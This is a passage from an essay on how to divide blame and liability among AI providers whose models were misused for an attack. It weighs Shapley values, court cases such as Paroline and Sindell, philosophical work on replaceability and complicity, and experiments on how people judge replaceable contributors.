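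But the Shapley value can be a bad guide for one provider acting alone. Suppose the provider has the staff to block only one of two kinds of misuse. The first would cause $10 million of harm, but three other models would certainly supply the same help, so the provider's Shapley share is $2.5 million even though blocking prevents nothing. The second would cause $2 million of harm, and no other model could help with it, so the provider's share is the full $2 million. If the provider went by Shapley shares, it would block the first and prevent no harm, when it could have prevented $2 million by blocking the second. The marginal contribution is the better guide here, unless the provider can get its rivals to block the first kind too.

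### Who counts as a contributor?

The Shapley value also depends on which models go into the calculation. In the attack that needs a plan, code and messages, the shares come out as follows:

| Models counted | P1 | C1 | All idle models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, C1 and M1 only | 1/3 | 1/3 | none counted |
| The same three, plus P2 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| The same three, plus P2, P3 and P4 | 1/60 | 7/15 | 1/20 |
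| All twelve | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

P1's share of the $10 million ranges from about $3.3 million to about $167,000, although the attacker did the same thing in every row. Adding the three idle planning models also raises C1's share from $3.3 million to nearly $4.7 million, although C1 wrote the same code for the same person. When all twelve are counted, the nine providers that gave no help owe a combined $7.5 million.

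Even if the idle providers' models were just as open to misuse, that is a weak reason to make those providers pay for this attack, since the attacker never approached them. It could be a reason to fine them for poor safeguards or to order improvements.

The Shapley value doesn't require assigning a share of the harm to models that weren't used. It gives nothing to a contributor that adds nothing, whatever order the contributors are added in. P2 gets a share only because the calculation is based on the harm each set of available models *could* have enabled. If it is based instead on which of the pieces actually used were enough for the attack, P2 adds nothing, and P1, C1 and M1 get 1/3 each. The second calculation is more defensible for dividing up a harm that has already happened.

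All these calculations leave out the attacker. If the attacker is added to P1, C1 and M1, each of the four gets 1/4, so the person who chose to commit the crime owes no more than a company whose model wrote some of the messages. With all twelve models included, the attacker gets about 66% and each model about 2.9%. The Shapley value measures how much the harm depends on each contributor, without considering intention or carelessness, so even the thirds for P1, C1 and M1 are at best a starting point for dividing whatever liability falls on providers.

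### *Paroline*: one man among thousands

Courts have had to divide harm among far larger groups. In *Paroline v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) considered the losses of a woman known as Amy, whose uncle had abused her as a child and produced images of the abuse that thousands of people later obtained. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing a collection that included two of the images, and federal law required offenders to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses". Her expert estimated her treatment costs and lost income at about $3.4 million. But Amy would have suffered the same losses without Paroline, and the government conceded that it was practically impossible to know whether her losses would have been even slightly smaller with fifty fewer offenders.

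The majority refused to let Paroline pay nothing. It would be nonsensical, they wrote, to deny victims a remedy because many people had hurt them rather than one. They also refused to make him pay the full amount, because that would charge him for the acts of thousands of strangers, with no practical way to recover the money from them. Instead, a court should order an amount that fits the defendant's "relative role in the causal process". It might consider how many other offenders there were, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed them or had any connection with their production. The majority gave no formula, but said the amount should be neither severe nor nominal.

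Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two other justices, objected that the statute did not allow this because it required the government to prove how much of the loss Paroline's own offence had caused, which nobody could do. He also argued that an offender's relative role can be judged only against everyone who contributed, so the number of offenders whom courts happen to convict is irrelevant. One estimate put Paroline's share at 1/71,000, which came to $47. Roberts could not see how a court that assessed the share fairly would avoid such trivial sums. Lower courts had already ordered payments ranging from $50 to $530,000 in similar cases.

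Justice Sotomayor dissented in the other direction. She would have made Paroline liable for the full amount, with a schedule of payments to prevent unfairness, because otherwise a victim could go without compensation for having been "victimized by too many". She argued in part that possessors act intentionally and as members of a common market. That argument would not carry over easily to an AI provider whose fault was careless design.

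Verdict's *The Supreme Court’s Approach to Restitution For Victims of Child Pornography Possession* (2014), a legal commentary, describes the majority's solution as an attempt to "split the baby". Roberts's criticism is hard to answer arithmetically, because the majority never explained how to turn its list of factors into an amount. Congress nevertheless kept the approach when it changed the law in 2018. Under the U.S. Code, courts must now base restitution on the defendant's relative role but order at least $3,000, and a ruling reproduced in *Appendices to Amended Petition* (2026) quotes the same standard.

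The majority and Roberts both compare a defendant with the other people who contributed to the harm, not with people who might have obtained the images but did not. This is the most useful point for the twelve models. It leaves P2 out of the calculation and makes P1's share depend on how its plan compares with C1's code and M1's messages. The majority's strongest reason against full liability, that thousands of strangers were involved, is also much weaker when there are only three providers.

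### *Sindell*: two hundred makers of one drug

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is closer to a case where the attacker got a plan from one of several similar models and nobody knows which. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and decades later she could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

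In an earlier California case, two hunters had both shot carelessly but only one had hit the victim, and each was liable in full unless he could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. The court thought it unfair to apply this rule unchanged to the five companies before it, because a company that Sindell hadn't sued might have made the pills her mother took. It decided instead that Sindell had to sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then owe a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

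Errors in individual cases are meant to cancel out over many cases. Suppose a company made 20% of the DES and the drug injured 1,000 women, each of whom lost $1 million. The company's own pills would have injured about 200 of them, causing about $200 million in harm. If it pays 20% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, it also pays $200 million. The court added that negligent companies should bear the cost before an innocent victim does, that they could insure against it, and that liability would encourage them to make safer products.

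Justice Richardson, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a company could now have to pay even when it was much more likely than not to have played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He added that companies California's courts could reach might end up paying for those they couldn't, and that the majority seemed to be choosing defendants partly because they were rich. He also pointed out that nobody knew what "substantial" meant, and the Supreme Court of California later had to consider whether a company with 10% of national sales met the standard.

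The rule gives little help to a provider making the substitution argument. It deals with uncertainty about who supplied the product, and there is none if records show that the plan came from P1. P2's provider could use the same records to get out of the case.

Even without records, market share would be a rougher measure for AI models than for DES. The pills were chemically identical, so a company with 20% of sales probably caused about 20% of the injuries. A model with half of all users and strong safeguards might produce very few harmful plans, while a small rival with weak safeguards produces most of them. A court would also need a separate rule for dividing the harm between the plan, the code and the messages, because market shares can only divide responsibility among suppliers of the same piece.

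### Does blame have to add up to 100%?

The providers' shares of compensation have to add up to the victims' loss, which is a fixed amount. If that loss is $10 million, nobody owes the victims more once they have received it. Even when the law makes each of two hunters liable for the whole injury, the victim can collect the money only once.

Blame has no such limit. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that talk of people sharing responsibility is misleading because it suggests a fixed quantity, with less for each person as more people join in. Suppose the attacker used complete plans from both P1 and P2. P1's provider was as careless as it would have been if the attacker had used only P1, and its model supplied the same help. It is hard to see why a second company's carelessness should halve the first company's blame.

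It is less clear what to say when each provider supplies only one necessary piece. One company whose model wrote the plan, the code and the messages seems more responsible than a company whose model wrote only the plan. Zimmerman denied that there is any such difference, on the ground that every cause needs the cooperation of other conditions. A gunshot kills only if nothing blocks the bullet, and nobody thinks the gunman less responsible on that account. But when people assign responsibility they usually treat an empty line of fire as background, and they would not treat C1's code that way. So there is a reasonable case that P1's provider is only partly responsible, because its model did only part of the work. (The Chockler-Halpern degree gives the opposite ranking, since it falls when a second plan is in use and stays at 1 when another model supplies an irreplaceable piece.)

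This reduction depends on what P1 did, not on how many other companies were at fault. It would be the same if the attacker had written the code without any AI model.

The difference between paying and being blamed may explain why the *Paroline* majority resisted the $47 figure. They wanted restitution both to compensate Amy and to show offenders that they had harmed a real person. Lewis & Clark Law School (2014) reports that the majority worried about leaving offenders with the "mistaken impression" that possession is a victimless crime. An order for $47 might be an accurate share of the loss and still give that impression. The later minimum of $3,000 cannot be a share of the loss, because if all 71,000 people in the estimate paid it, the total would be $213 million, more than sixty times Amy's estimated losses.

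P1's provider might likewise owe a third of the compensation, but it could deserve severe criticism or almost none, depending on what it knew about the customer and how careful it had been.

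## Does being replaceable excuse a provider?

A provider can admit that P1 helped cause the attack without admitting blame, because people can cause harm and still have a good excuse. Replaceability is most persuasive as an excuse in an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells the case, his health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job researching chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his doubts who will work harder at it.

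Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes Williams as saying that, on this view, George should accept the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons research would go more slowly.

P1's provider can describe its position in the same way. Suppose a filter for dangerous planning requests would cost $1 million, including the cost of turning away honest users. Suppose also that without P1's help, the attacker would certainly go to P2 and do the same $10 million of damage. The total loss is then $11 million with the filter and $10 million without it. If P2 also keeps no records that could help the police, the filter does even more harm. Anyone who accepts these figures and thinks that only outcomes matter has to agree that the provider should leave the filter out.

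Williams rejected the idea that only outcomes matter. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what other people do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. The integrity objection is hard to apply to a company, which has no conscience, though its employees do. But the objection about responsibility is a problem for a provider that wants to use the utilitarian argument. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 13 Williams, "A Critique of Utilitarianism"* explains, a theory of this kind draws no moral line between bringing something about and failing to prevent it. The provider would escape blame for a plan that its own model wrote, but it would have to answer for any attack it could easily have prevented, including attacks carried out with its rivals' models.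 If it knew of a flaw in P2 and did not disclose it, that could be as bad as supplying a plan.

### Glover's limits on the argument

Glover accepted that outcomes are what matter. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an act is not wrong if it really would make no difference. But he complained that people reach this conclusion too quickly, after looking only at the most obvious effect of what they do.

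He did not think "What if everyone did that?" was a good reply. If a country disarms because every country should, but no other country does, it may be destroyed. Similarly, if a provider adds a filter because every provider should, it may spend $1 million and prevent nothing.

One limit applies to harms that build up gradually. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, but all of them go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, rather than for none. The same reasoning would apply if a hundred models each wrote a few of the fake reviews that ruined a business. It doesn't help with the attack in the twelve-model example, because the attacker there either has a plan or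 does not.

For cases like that one, Glover relied on side effects. A scientist who refuses to work on weapons can do something more useful, which the person who takes the weapons job might not have done otherwise. Refusing on principle may also lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a provider that has paid for its own filter has more credibility than one that hasn't when it presses rivals to add a filter or asks for a law requiring them to.

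Glover also described what he called spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. Suppose P1's provider adds the filter, and each of the other three planning providers has an 80% chance of following if the one before it does. All four then add filters 51% of the time, which prevents $5.1 million of harm on average. The filters cost about $3 million on average, so starting the spiral is worthwhile. But if each chance is only 50%, the filters prevent $1.25 million of harm on average and cost nearly $1.9 million. Glover admitted that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

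He also admitted that side effects do not always defeat the excuse. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might be justified in taking the weapons job. A small provider that its rivals ignore might be in a similar position.

Many people would still want to say, "It may happen, but not through me." Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a remark in the novelist's Nobel lecture. He was suspicious of it because someone who follows it may leave others worse off, and because it assumes that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. He thought we find it attractive partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire someone for refusing to take part and still think refusing was wrong.

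If a provider left out a filter because it did not care whether its model helped attackers, people can criticise it for that indifference whatever the outcome. This is true even if the filter would have changed nothing, or if leaving it out was the better choice.

### Parfit on what people do together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports part of the provider's defence. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and I know that someone else will save the life if I don't. Parfit says I should save the arm, because my choice makes no difference to whether the first person lives. For the same reason, he counts an act as harming someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

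But Parfit also argued that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If X and Y shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

This needs a limit on who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore defined the people who together cause a harm as the *smallest* group that would have prevented it if every member had acted differently. In the shooting, that group is X and Y. The definition also gives a sensible answer for AI models if the attacker used complete plans from both P1 and P2 and no other planning model existed. Leaving the attacker aside,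 the smallest group is then the two planning providers, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

The clause gives the wrong result in the twelve-model example. The obvious candidates for responsibility are the providers of P1, C1 and M1, but a group of providers could have stopped the attack only if it included all four providers of the same piece. There are therefore three smallest groups that could have stopped it, one for each piece, and three of the four members of each group gave the attacker no help.

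Parfit knew that his clause could fail to pick out a single group. In one of his examples, five people stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, although four would be enough. The rescue would fail only if at least two of them stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. He said that such cases need a further claim.

If the attacker had decided not to attack, there would have been no harm, so he forms a group of one, which is smaller than any group of four. Read literally, the clause would therefore put all the wrongdoing on him and clear every provider. There seems to be good reason not to read it literally, since it would also clear any accomplice whom the criminal could have replaced, including one who knew everything and wanted the crime to succeed.

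One problem is that "acted differently" could refer to releasing a model or to helping this attacker. Twelve providers released models that were open to misuse, but only three of those models gave this attacker any help. If we are judging the release, it makes sense to include P2's provider, which could have released a safer model. The four planning releases together ensured that anyone who wanted such a plan could get one, and each release may have been wrong for that reason. But then P2's provider belongs to the group as much as P1's does, and it makes no difference that P1 wrote the plan.

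If the act is instead the help that a model gave, P2's provider performed no relevant act, because all the planning help came from P1. Whether the attack would have failed without that help depends on whether we assume the attacker would have turned to P2, and Parfit's clause does not specify whether to assume this.

A provider can exploit this ambiguity. If critics object to its releasing the model, it can reply that rivals released similar ones, and if they object to the help the model gave the attacker, it can reply that a rival's model would have helped instead. Evidence for one reply does not support the other, because the first is about what rivals did and the second is about what would have happened.

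### Harms that would have happened anyway

*The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) offers a way to decide whether to let P2 step in. In its example, Sam plans to shoot the mayor. His friend Jack, who also wants the mayor dead, fears that Sam will lose his nerve, so he secretly installs a device in Sam's brain that will make him shoot if he wavers. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering, so the device never intervenes. Sam is plainly responsible for the death, even though the mayor would have died whatever Sam decided.

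Joan's case is different. She sees a missile heading for Washington and can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city, but she cannot stop it from hitting the city. If she deflects it, she is responsible for where it lands, but she does not seem responsible for Washington being bombed. Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, so that cannot explain why their responsibility differs.

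Fischer and Ravizza's test for the difference works roughly like this:

1. Identify how the harm actually came about, from the person's decision to the result.
2. Imagine that the person had acted differently.
3. Leave out any event that did not actually happen but would have started another route to the same harm.
4. See whether the harm still occurs. If it does not, the person can be responsible for it.

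If Sam had not fired, and the device had stayed off as it actually did, the mayor would have lived. If Joan had done nothing, the missile would still have hit Washington, because someone had already launched it.

P1's provider is in Sam's position. If P1 had refused, and we leave out the request to P2 because it never happened, the attacker would have had no plan. The provider might object that the attacker's determination was real, and that going to P2 would only have been the next step in what he was already doing. Fischer and Ravizza admit it can be unclear what counts as starting a new route. But they say lightning can start the chain of events that burns down a house even though earlier weather produced the lightning. Similarly, a new request to a different company's model seems to start a new route, even if the attacker's existing determination would have led to it.

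A provider could also be in Joan's position. Suppose the attacker already had a finished plan from P2, was about to use it, and went to P1 only to pick a different victim. P1's provider might then be responsible for who suffered, but not for the fact that there was an attack.

Swenson disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza about what people like Sam are responsible for. He holds that people are responsible for something only if they could have acted so that it would not, or at least might not, have happened. He defends this with the case of John, who sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. John doesn't know there are sharks in the water, which would have killed him before he reached the child. John does not seem responsible for the child's death, since he could not have prevented it.

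This principle helps a provider less than it seems to, because Swenson separates how much blame people deserve from what they deserve it for. If Jane ignores a drowning child in water without sharks, she is responsible for the death and John is not, but they deserve the same amount of blame because each thought a rescue was possible. Swenson also holds that if Alissa's rock breaks a window that Emily would otherwise have broken, Alissa is responsible for causing the window to break but not for the fact that it broke. She deserves as much blame as if Emily had not been there, and she is fully liable for the damage.

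On Swenson's view, P1's provider could deny responsibility for the fact that an attack took place. But the provider would seem to gain little by this, because it would still be responsible for whatever it could have avoided, such as its own part in causing the attack, and its blame and liability would be no smaller.

A provider's beliefs could matter more than whether a substitute existed. John does not know about the sharks, and Alissa does not know about Emily. Someone who saw the sharks and stayed on the beach would deserve no blame. By the same reasoning, a provider that had good evidence about its rivals' models when it decided against a filter has a better excuse than one that learned about P2 only afterwards. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza do not hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person brought it about *solely* because they believed they could not prevent it. Few providers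 could meet that condition, because a company that leaves out a filter usually also wants to save money or release its model sooner.

Knowing about a substitute does not always excuse someone, though. Even if Sam had known about the device, shooting would still have been murder. The person who sees the sharks fails to prevent a death, while Sam kills. So it matters whether we blame the provider for supplying the plan or for failing to stop its model from supplying it.

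### Two missing safeguards

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, gives an example of failing to prevent a harm. A dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant, and the plant will explode unless two workers in different rooms each press a button at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

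Neither worker could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other button would have stayed unpressed. Sartorio argues that neither worker's individual failure caused the explosion, but that both workers are responsible for it. Otherwise each worker's neglect would excuse the other's, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because both neglected their jobs. On her account, the failure to press both buttons together caused the explosion, and each worker is responsible for the explosion because each shares responsibility for that joint failure.

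Now suppose that P1 and P2 are the only planning models and neither has a filter. The attacker uses P1. If only P1 had had a filter, he would have switched to P2. A filter on P2 alone would have made no difference, because he never used P2. Only filters on both models would have stopped him. If Sartorio is right about the workers, neither provider can excuse its missing filter by pointing out that the other provider had none either. The providers have even less of an excuse than the workers, because they had months to contact each other.

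The argument also applies to P2's provider, even though its model gave no help, but it concerns only the missing filters. P1's provider must also answer for the plan its model wrote, so P2's provider can share responsibility for the lack of protection without owing an equal share of the damages.

Swenson's principle leads to a different answer, since neither worker could have prevented the explosion. Swenson would presumably say that neither is responsible for it, but that both deserve as much blame as if they were. On either view, one worker's laziness does not reduce the other's blame.

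In a second version of the example, an automatic mechanism is supposed to press the other button, but that button gets stuck. The remaining worker still doesn't press his. Sartorio thinks the worker is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. A mechanical failure can excuse someone from responsibility for an outcome in a way that another person's wrongdoing can't.

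If this is right, it matters how the substitute became available. P2's provider might have built a careful filter that failed because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, or the substitute might be a chemistry textbook that its publisher was entitled to print. In either case, P1's provider would be in the position of the worker whose colleague's button was stuck. The same would be true if the substitute were an open-weight model whose release was reasonable at the time. But if the release was reckless, the attack was possible because two companies were careless, and P1's provider has no such excuse.

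I would not rely much on the stuck-button case, however, because the workers did not cause the leak, whereas P1's provider built and released the model that wrote the plan. A closer comparison is a worker who spilled the chemical himself and then ignored his button. It is much less clear that a fault in the other button would excuse him.

### Taking part without sharing the aim

The arguments so far concern what would have happened without the provider. Another approach is to consider whether someone took part in the wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part changes nothing. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference.

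This would cover two attackers who work together, but a provider does not share the attacker's aim. P1's provider has probably never heard of the attacker and would have stopped him if it had understood what he was doing. Its other customers include people defending against attacks like his. Holding the provider responsible for taking part therefore requires a basis other than a shared aim.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong they do not want to happen. The contribution need not have been essential in fact, but it must be essential in at least one way events could have gone. P1's plan meets this condition because the substitutes might all have failed. With the earlier made-up figures, where each substitute independently had a 41% chance of working, P1's plan would have been essential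 about 21% of the time.

If P1's provider knew what this customer was planning and kept serving him, the lack of a shared aim hardly matters. The provider would be like a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he will stab. Few people would excuse the shopkeeper on the grounds that the man could have bought a knife next door.

Usually a provider knows only that some of its customers will misuse the model, and it has to weigh that risk against the good the model does. It can fairly take substitutes into account, because they lower the harm it should expect its model to add. But it has to consider all the attackers it can expect, not only the one who was caught. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances that someone takes many times. A nuclear engineer should not dismiss a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe in each component if there are many components and many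 reactors. Similarly, if there is a 0.1% chance that all of P1's substitutes would fail, P1 makes no difference to most attacks. But if 10,000 attackers use P1, it can expect to make the difference in about ten.

A provider that never considered the risk was negligent, meaning that it failed to take the care it should have taken. Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that people are blameworthy for an outcome if and only if a poor quality of will towards it, such as not caring enough, was among its causes. On this view, if P1 had no filter because its provider did not care who might get hurt, and the plan reached the attacker as a result, the provider is to blame for the attack. If its engineers took the risk seriously and made an honest mistake, the provider is not to blame. The number of substitutes does not directly matter to blame on this account, as long as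 the provider's indifference was still a cause.

Negligence also presupposes that the provider ought to have done something, and the provider can reply that it had no reason to add a useless filter. Gunnemyr answers that people can have a reason to act even when the outcome will be the same. They have such a reason if acting would bring a good outcome closer, or make it more secure, within the range of relevant possibilities. If four planning models are on sale and none is filtered, four providers have to add filters before the attack fails, but once P1 has added one, only three more have to.

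This depends on which possibilities are relevant. If the providers of P2, P3 and P4 might realistically add filters, P1's filter is a step towards safety. But if one of those models is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, the attack may have no realistic way to fail, and in that case P1's provider has no reason of this kind to add a filter.

In *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, the philosopher Tiefensee (2019) argues more directly against excusing yourself by pointing to others. Her example is Charles, who drives for pleasure and says that climate change will happen whether he drives or not. She imagines that it takes 30 units of carbon dioxide to cause climate change. If only Charles and Philip drive, emitting 10 and 20 units, they are clearly responsible. If Elizabeth and Harry then start driving too, emitting 15 and 10 units, Charles's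 emissions are no longer necessary, because Philip and Elizabeth together emit enough. But it would be strange if Charles stopped being responsible just because more people started driving.

Tiefensee argues that several sets of drivers are each sufficient to cause the harm, and that they differ only in their members. Charles has no moral ground for singling out the sets that leave him out. If he could do so, Elizabeth could point to the set of Charles, Philip and Harry, which leaves her out.

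Among the twelve models, being replaceable does not excuse P1's provider, whether we are judging releases or actual help. If releases count, there are 64 sufficient sets of three models, and 48 of them do not include P1. But every other model is also absent from 48 sets, so its provider could offer the same excuse. If only actual help counts, the only set is P1, C1 and M1, so P1's provider has no alternative set to point to.

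A defender of the provider could say that Tiefensee assumes what she needs to prove, since the defence is that responsibility *can* disappear when others make one's contribution unnecessary. Her example does make that hard to believe when other providers' releases made the contribution unnecessary, because those providers acted in the same way. It is weaker evidence when the cause was a textbook or an accident, where nobody else did anything wrong.

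### Can a provider treat its rivals' carelessness as a fact?

When a company decides what to spend on safety, it can hardly ignore what its rivals do. If P2 has no filter and never will, that is as much a fact about the world as the price of computer chips, and a plan that ignored it would be a bad plan. The difficulty comes when both companies reason like this. With P1 and P2 as the only planning models, a filter costing $1 million each and $10 million of harm at stake, the total losses are:

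| | P2 has no filter | P2 has a filter |
|---|---|---|
| **P1 has no filter** | $10 million | $11 million |
| **P1 has a filter** | $11 million | $2 million |

If P1's provider assumes that P2 has no filter, its best choice is to have none either, and P2's provider can reason the same way about P1. Both assumptions are then correct, and the total loss is $8 million higher than if both models had filters. This holds even if both companies care only about reducing the total loss.

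Parfit says that in choices with this structure, people should do more than make the best choice given what the other person did. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and if they can persuade the group to do so, they should. P1's provider might, for example, offer to add a filter if P2's provider does the same. Such an offer costs little, because the provider doesn't have to spend the $1 million if its rival says no.

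A provider that made a serious offer of this kind without success has a much better claim to treat P2's missing filter as fixed than one that never asked and might have been able to change it. If P2's provider left out its filter partly because P1 had none, P1's provider helped cause the carelessness it now cites in its defence.

If two providers both left out a filter and each could escape responsibility for an attack by pointing to the other, nobody would be responsible. The same objection came up earlier for two negligent people, and Fischer and Ravizza make the same point about two assassins who shoot a president at the same moment without knowing about each other.

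It is sometimes permissible to take another person's wrongdoing as given. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y can save a different person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned victim at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. Y did not cause the poisoning, cannot undo it, and does a great deal of good by acting.

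A provider could be in a similar position if it releases a useful model with good safeguards when a careless rival already sells an equally capable one. Some attackers will get past the safeguards, but most of them would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway, and the new model's honest users benefit. The provider can fairly cite the rival as a reason for releasing the model, but not as a reason for leaving out a filter that both of them should have had.

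## Do people blame replaceable contributors less?

Philosophers disagree about whether replaceability excuses anyone, but jurors, customers and a company's own engineers will form their own views. Psychologists have tested whether observers hold people less responsible when someone else could have taken their place, and economists have tested whether people behave worse when they expect the harm to happen anyway. Even if both effects exist, the observers could be mistaken and the behaviour could still be morally wrong.

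### Shipbuilders with and without spares

Wu and Gerstenberg gave participants a task with the same structure as the twelve-model example. A village needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor to build a ship, and it may have several of each. Participants saw who had helped build a ship and how many others in each trade the village could have asked. They then rated how responsible each helper was for the ship, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

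Wu and Gerstenberg's counterfactual replacement model predicts the ratings by imagining that, say, the carpenter had refused. The village then asks the other carpenters one by one, and the ship fails only if they all refuse too. If the other carpenters would agree with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The predicted rating falls as this number rises. The same calculation earlier gave P1's three substitutes a 79% chance of saving the attack.

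The first experiment had 100 participants. Half rated craftspeople, and half rated gears in a machine that worked on the same principle. Each helper had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as replacements were added, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. Participants did not know how likely a spare craftsperson was to agree, so Wu and Gerstenberg estimated the figure that best fitted the ratings, which was 40%. If people judged P1 as they judged the carpenter, the fitted model would give these ratings:

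| Idle substitutes for P1 | Chance that at least one steps in | Predicted rating | Chockler-Halpern degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88 | 1 |
| 1 | 40% | 77 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 64% | 70 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 78% | 66 | 1/4 |

The last two columns use different scales, but the ratings clearly fall much more slowly than the degrees. Even a carpenter whose replacement was certain would be rated about 60. In the two later experiments, the estimated gap between an irreplaceable craftsperson and a certainly replaceable one was only 13 to 16 points. A provider could hope that observers like these would blame it somewhat less, but not that they would excuse it entirely.

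Participants in the first experiment might have only counted the spare craftspeople. So in the second, with another 100 people, Wu and Gerstenberg also varied how busy each spare was. Helpers with four spares who had time to help got an average rating of 63.3, while helpers with four busy spares got 69.5. A model that included busyness fitted the ratings better than one that included only the number of spares. By analogy, a substitute AI model should lower a provider's rating less if an attacker would struggle to use it.

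The third experiment, with 100 Stanford students, varied how likely the actual helper had been to agree. On a rival theory, responsibility depends on how easily we can imagine the person acting differently, multiplied by how likely that was to change the outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that this would make a determined killer less responsible than a hesitant one. The ratings tended in the opposite direction, clearly for gears but only weakly for people. For craftspeople, the replaceability account's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings, against 0.63 for the rival theory. These results give a provider little reason to expect that it will seem less responsible because its model never refuses anyone.

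Many participants ignored the spares. The ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment best fitted a model in which replacements make no difference. The same was true of 17 people in the second experiment and 10 in the third.

### Credit for a ship and blame for an attack

The outcome was good in all three experiments. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes in the same way, but they did not test this. They also note that people's blame tends to be more extreme than their praise, so the size of the reduction could be quite different.

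There is some indirect evidence that people blame replaceable contributors less. Gantman and colleagues (2020) found that people hold someone who makes a decision more responsible than someone who carries it out, possibly because the second person is easier to replace. But the person who decides, like the attacker in combined misuse, also chose the goal, which could explain the result even if replaceability had no effect.

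Experiments on group voting measure punishment, which is closer to blame. When people vote one after another on an unfair split of money, the voter who settles the result is typically punished more than the others. However, the others did vote, whereas an idle P2 did nothing.

We also don't know what participants meant by "responsible". They lowered their ratings for replaceable gears as well as for replaceable people, even though people don't blame gears. Wu and Gerstenberg say that their model concerns causal responsibility and leaves out intentions and character. A low rating for P1 might therefore mean that its plan mattered less, without implying that its provider behaved better.

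(The comparison with gears has a weakness. Wu and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, admitted that they had not assigned participants to people or gears at random, as the original paper claimed. The first 50 participants in each experiment got craftspeople and the next 50 got gears. The main finding survives, because each participant rated helpers with different numbers of replacements.)

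Wu and Gerstenberg also suggest that people who break a norm may seem more responsible because most others would have followed it, which makes them harder to replace. If so, a provider that leaves out a filter would get more blame when all its rivals have one than when the whole industry is equally careless.

### A mouse or ten euros

*Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, studied what people do rather than how others judge them. Participants could save a mouse's life or take money and let it die. About 46% of those who decided alone accepted €10. In a market with many buyers and sellers, where a trade killed the mouse, about 76% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. A University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), links this to the thought that "If I don't buy or sell now, someone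 else will."

That cannot be the whole explanation, because willingness was also much higher in a market with a single buyer and a single seller, where no rival trader could step in. In *Of morals, markets and mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2015) object that even the labels "buyer" and "seller" are misleading, because the two players had symmetrical roles. Sutter and colleagues (2020) point out that competition can push prices down without anyone's morals getting worse.

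*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) makes the most damaging criticism of Falk and Szech's experiment, which compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. The difference disappeared when people also made the decision alone repeatedly.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, ran an experiment without a market. 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group had chosen. Each could take €10, but if even one person did, all eight mice died. A refusal could therefore save the mice only if the other seven people also refused. The four planning providers are in a similar position when they decide whether to add filters.

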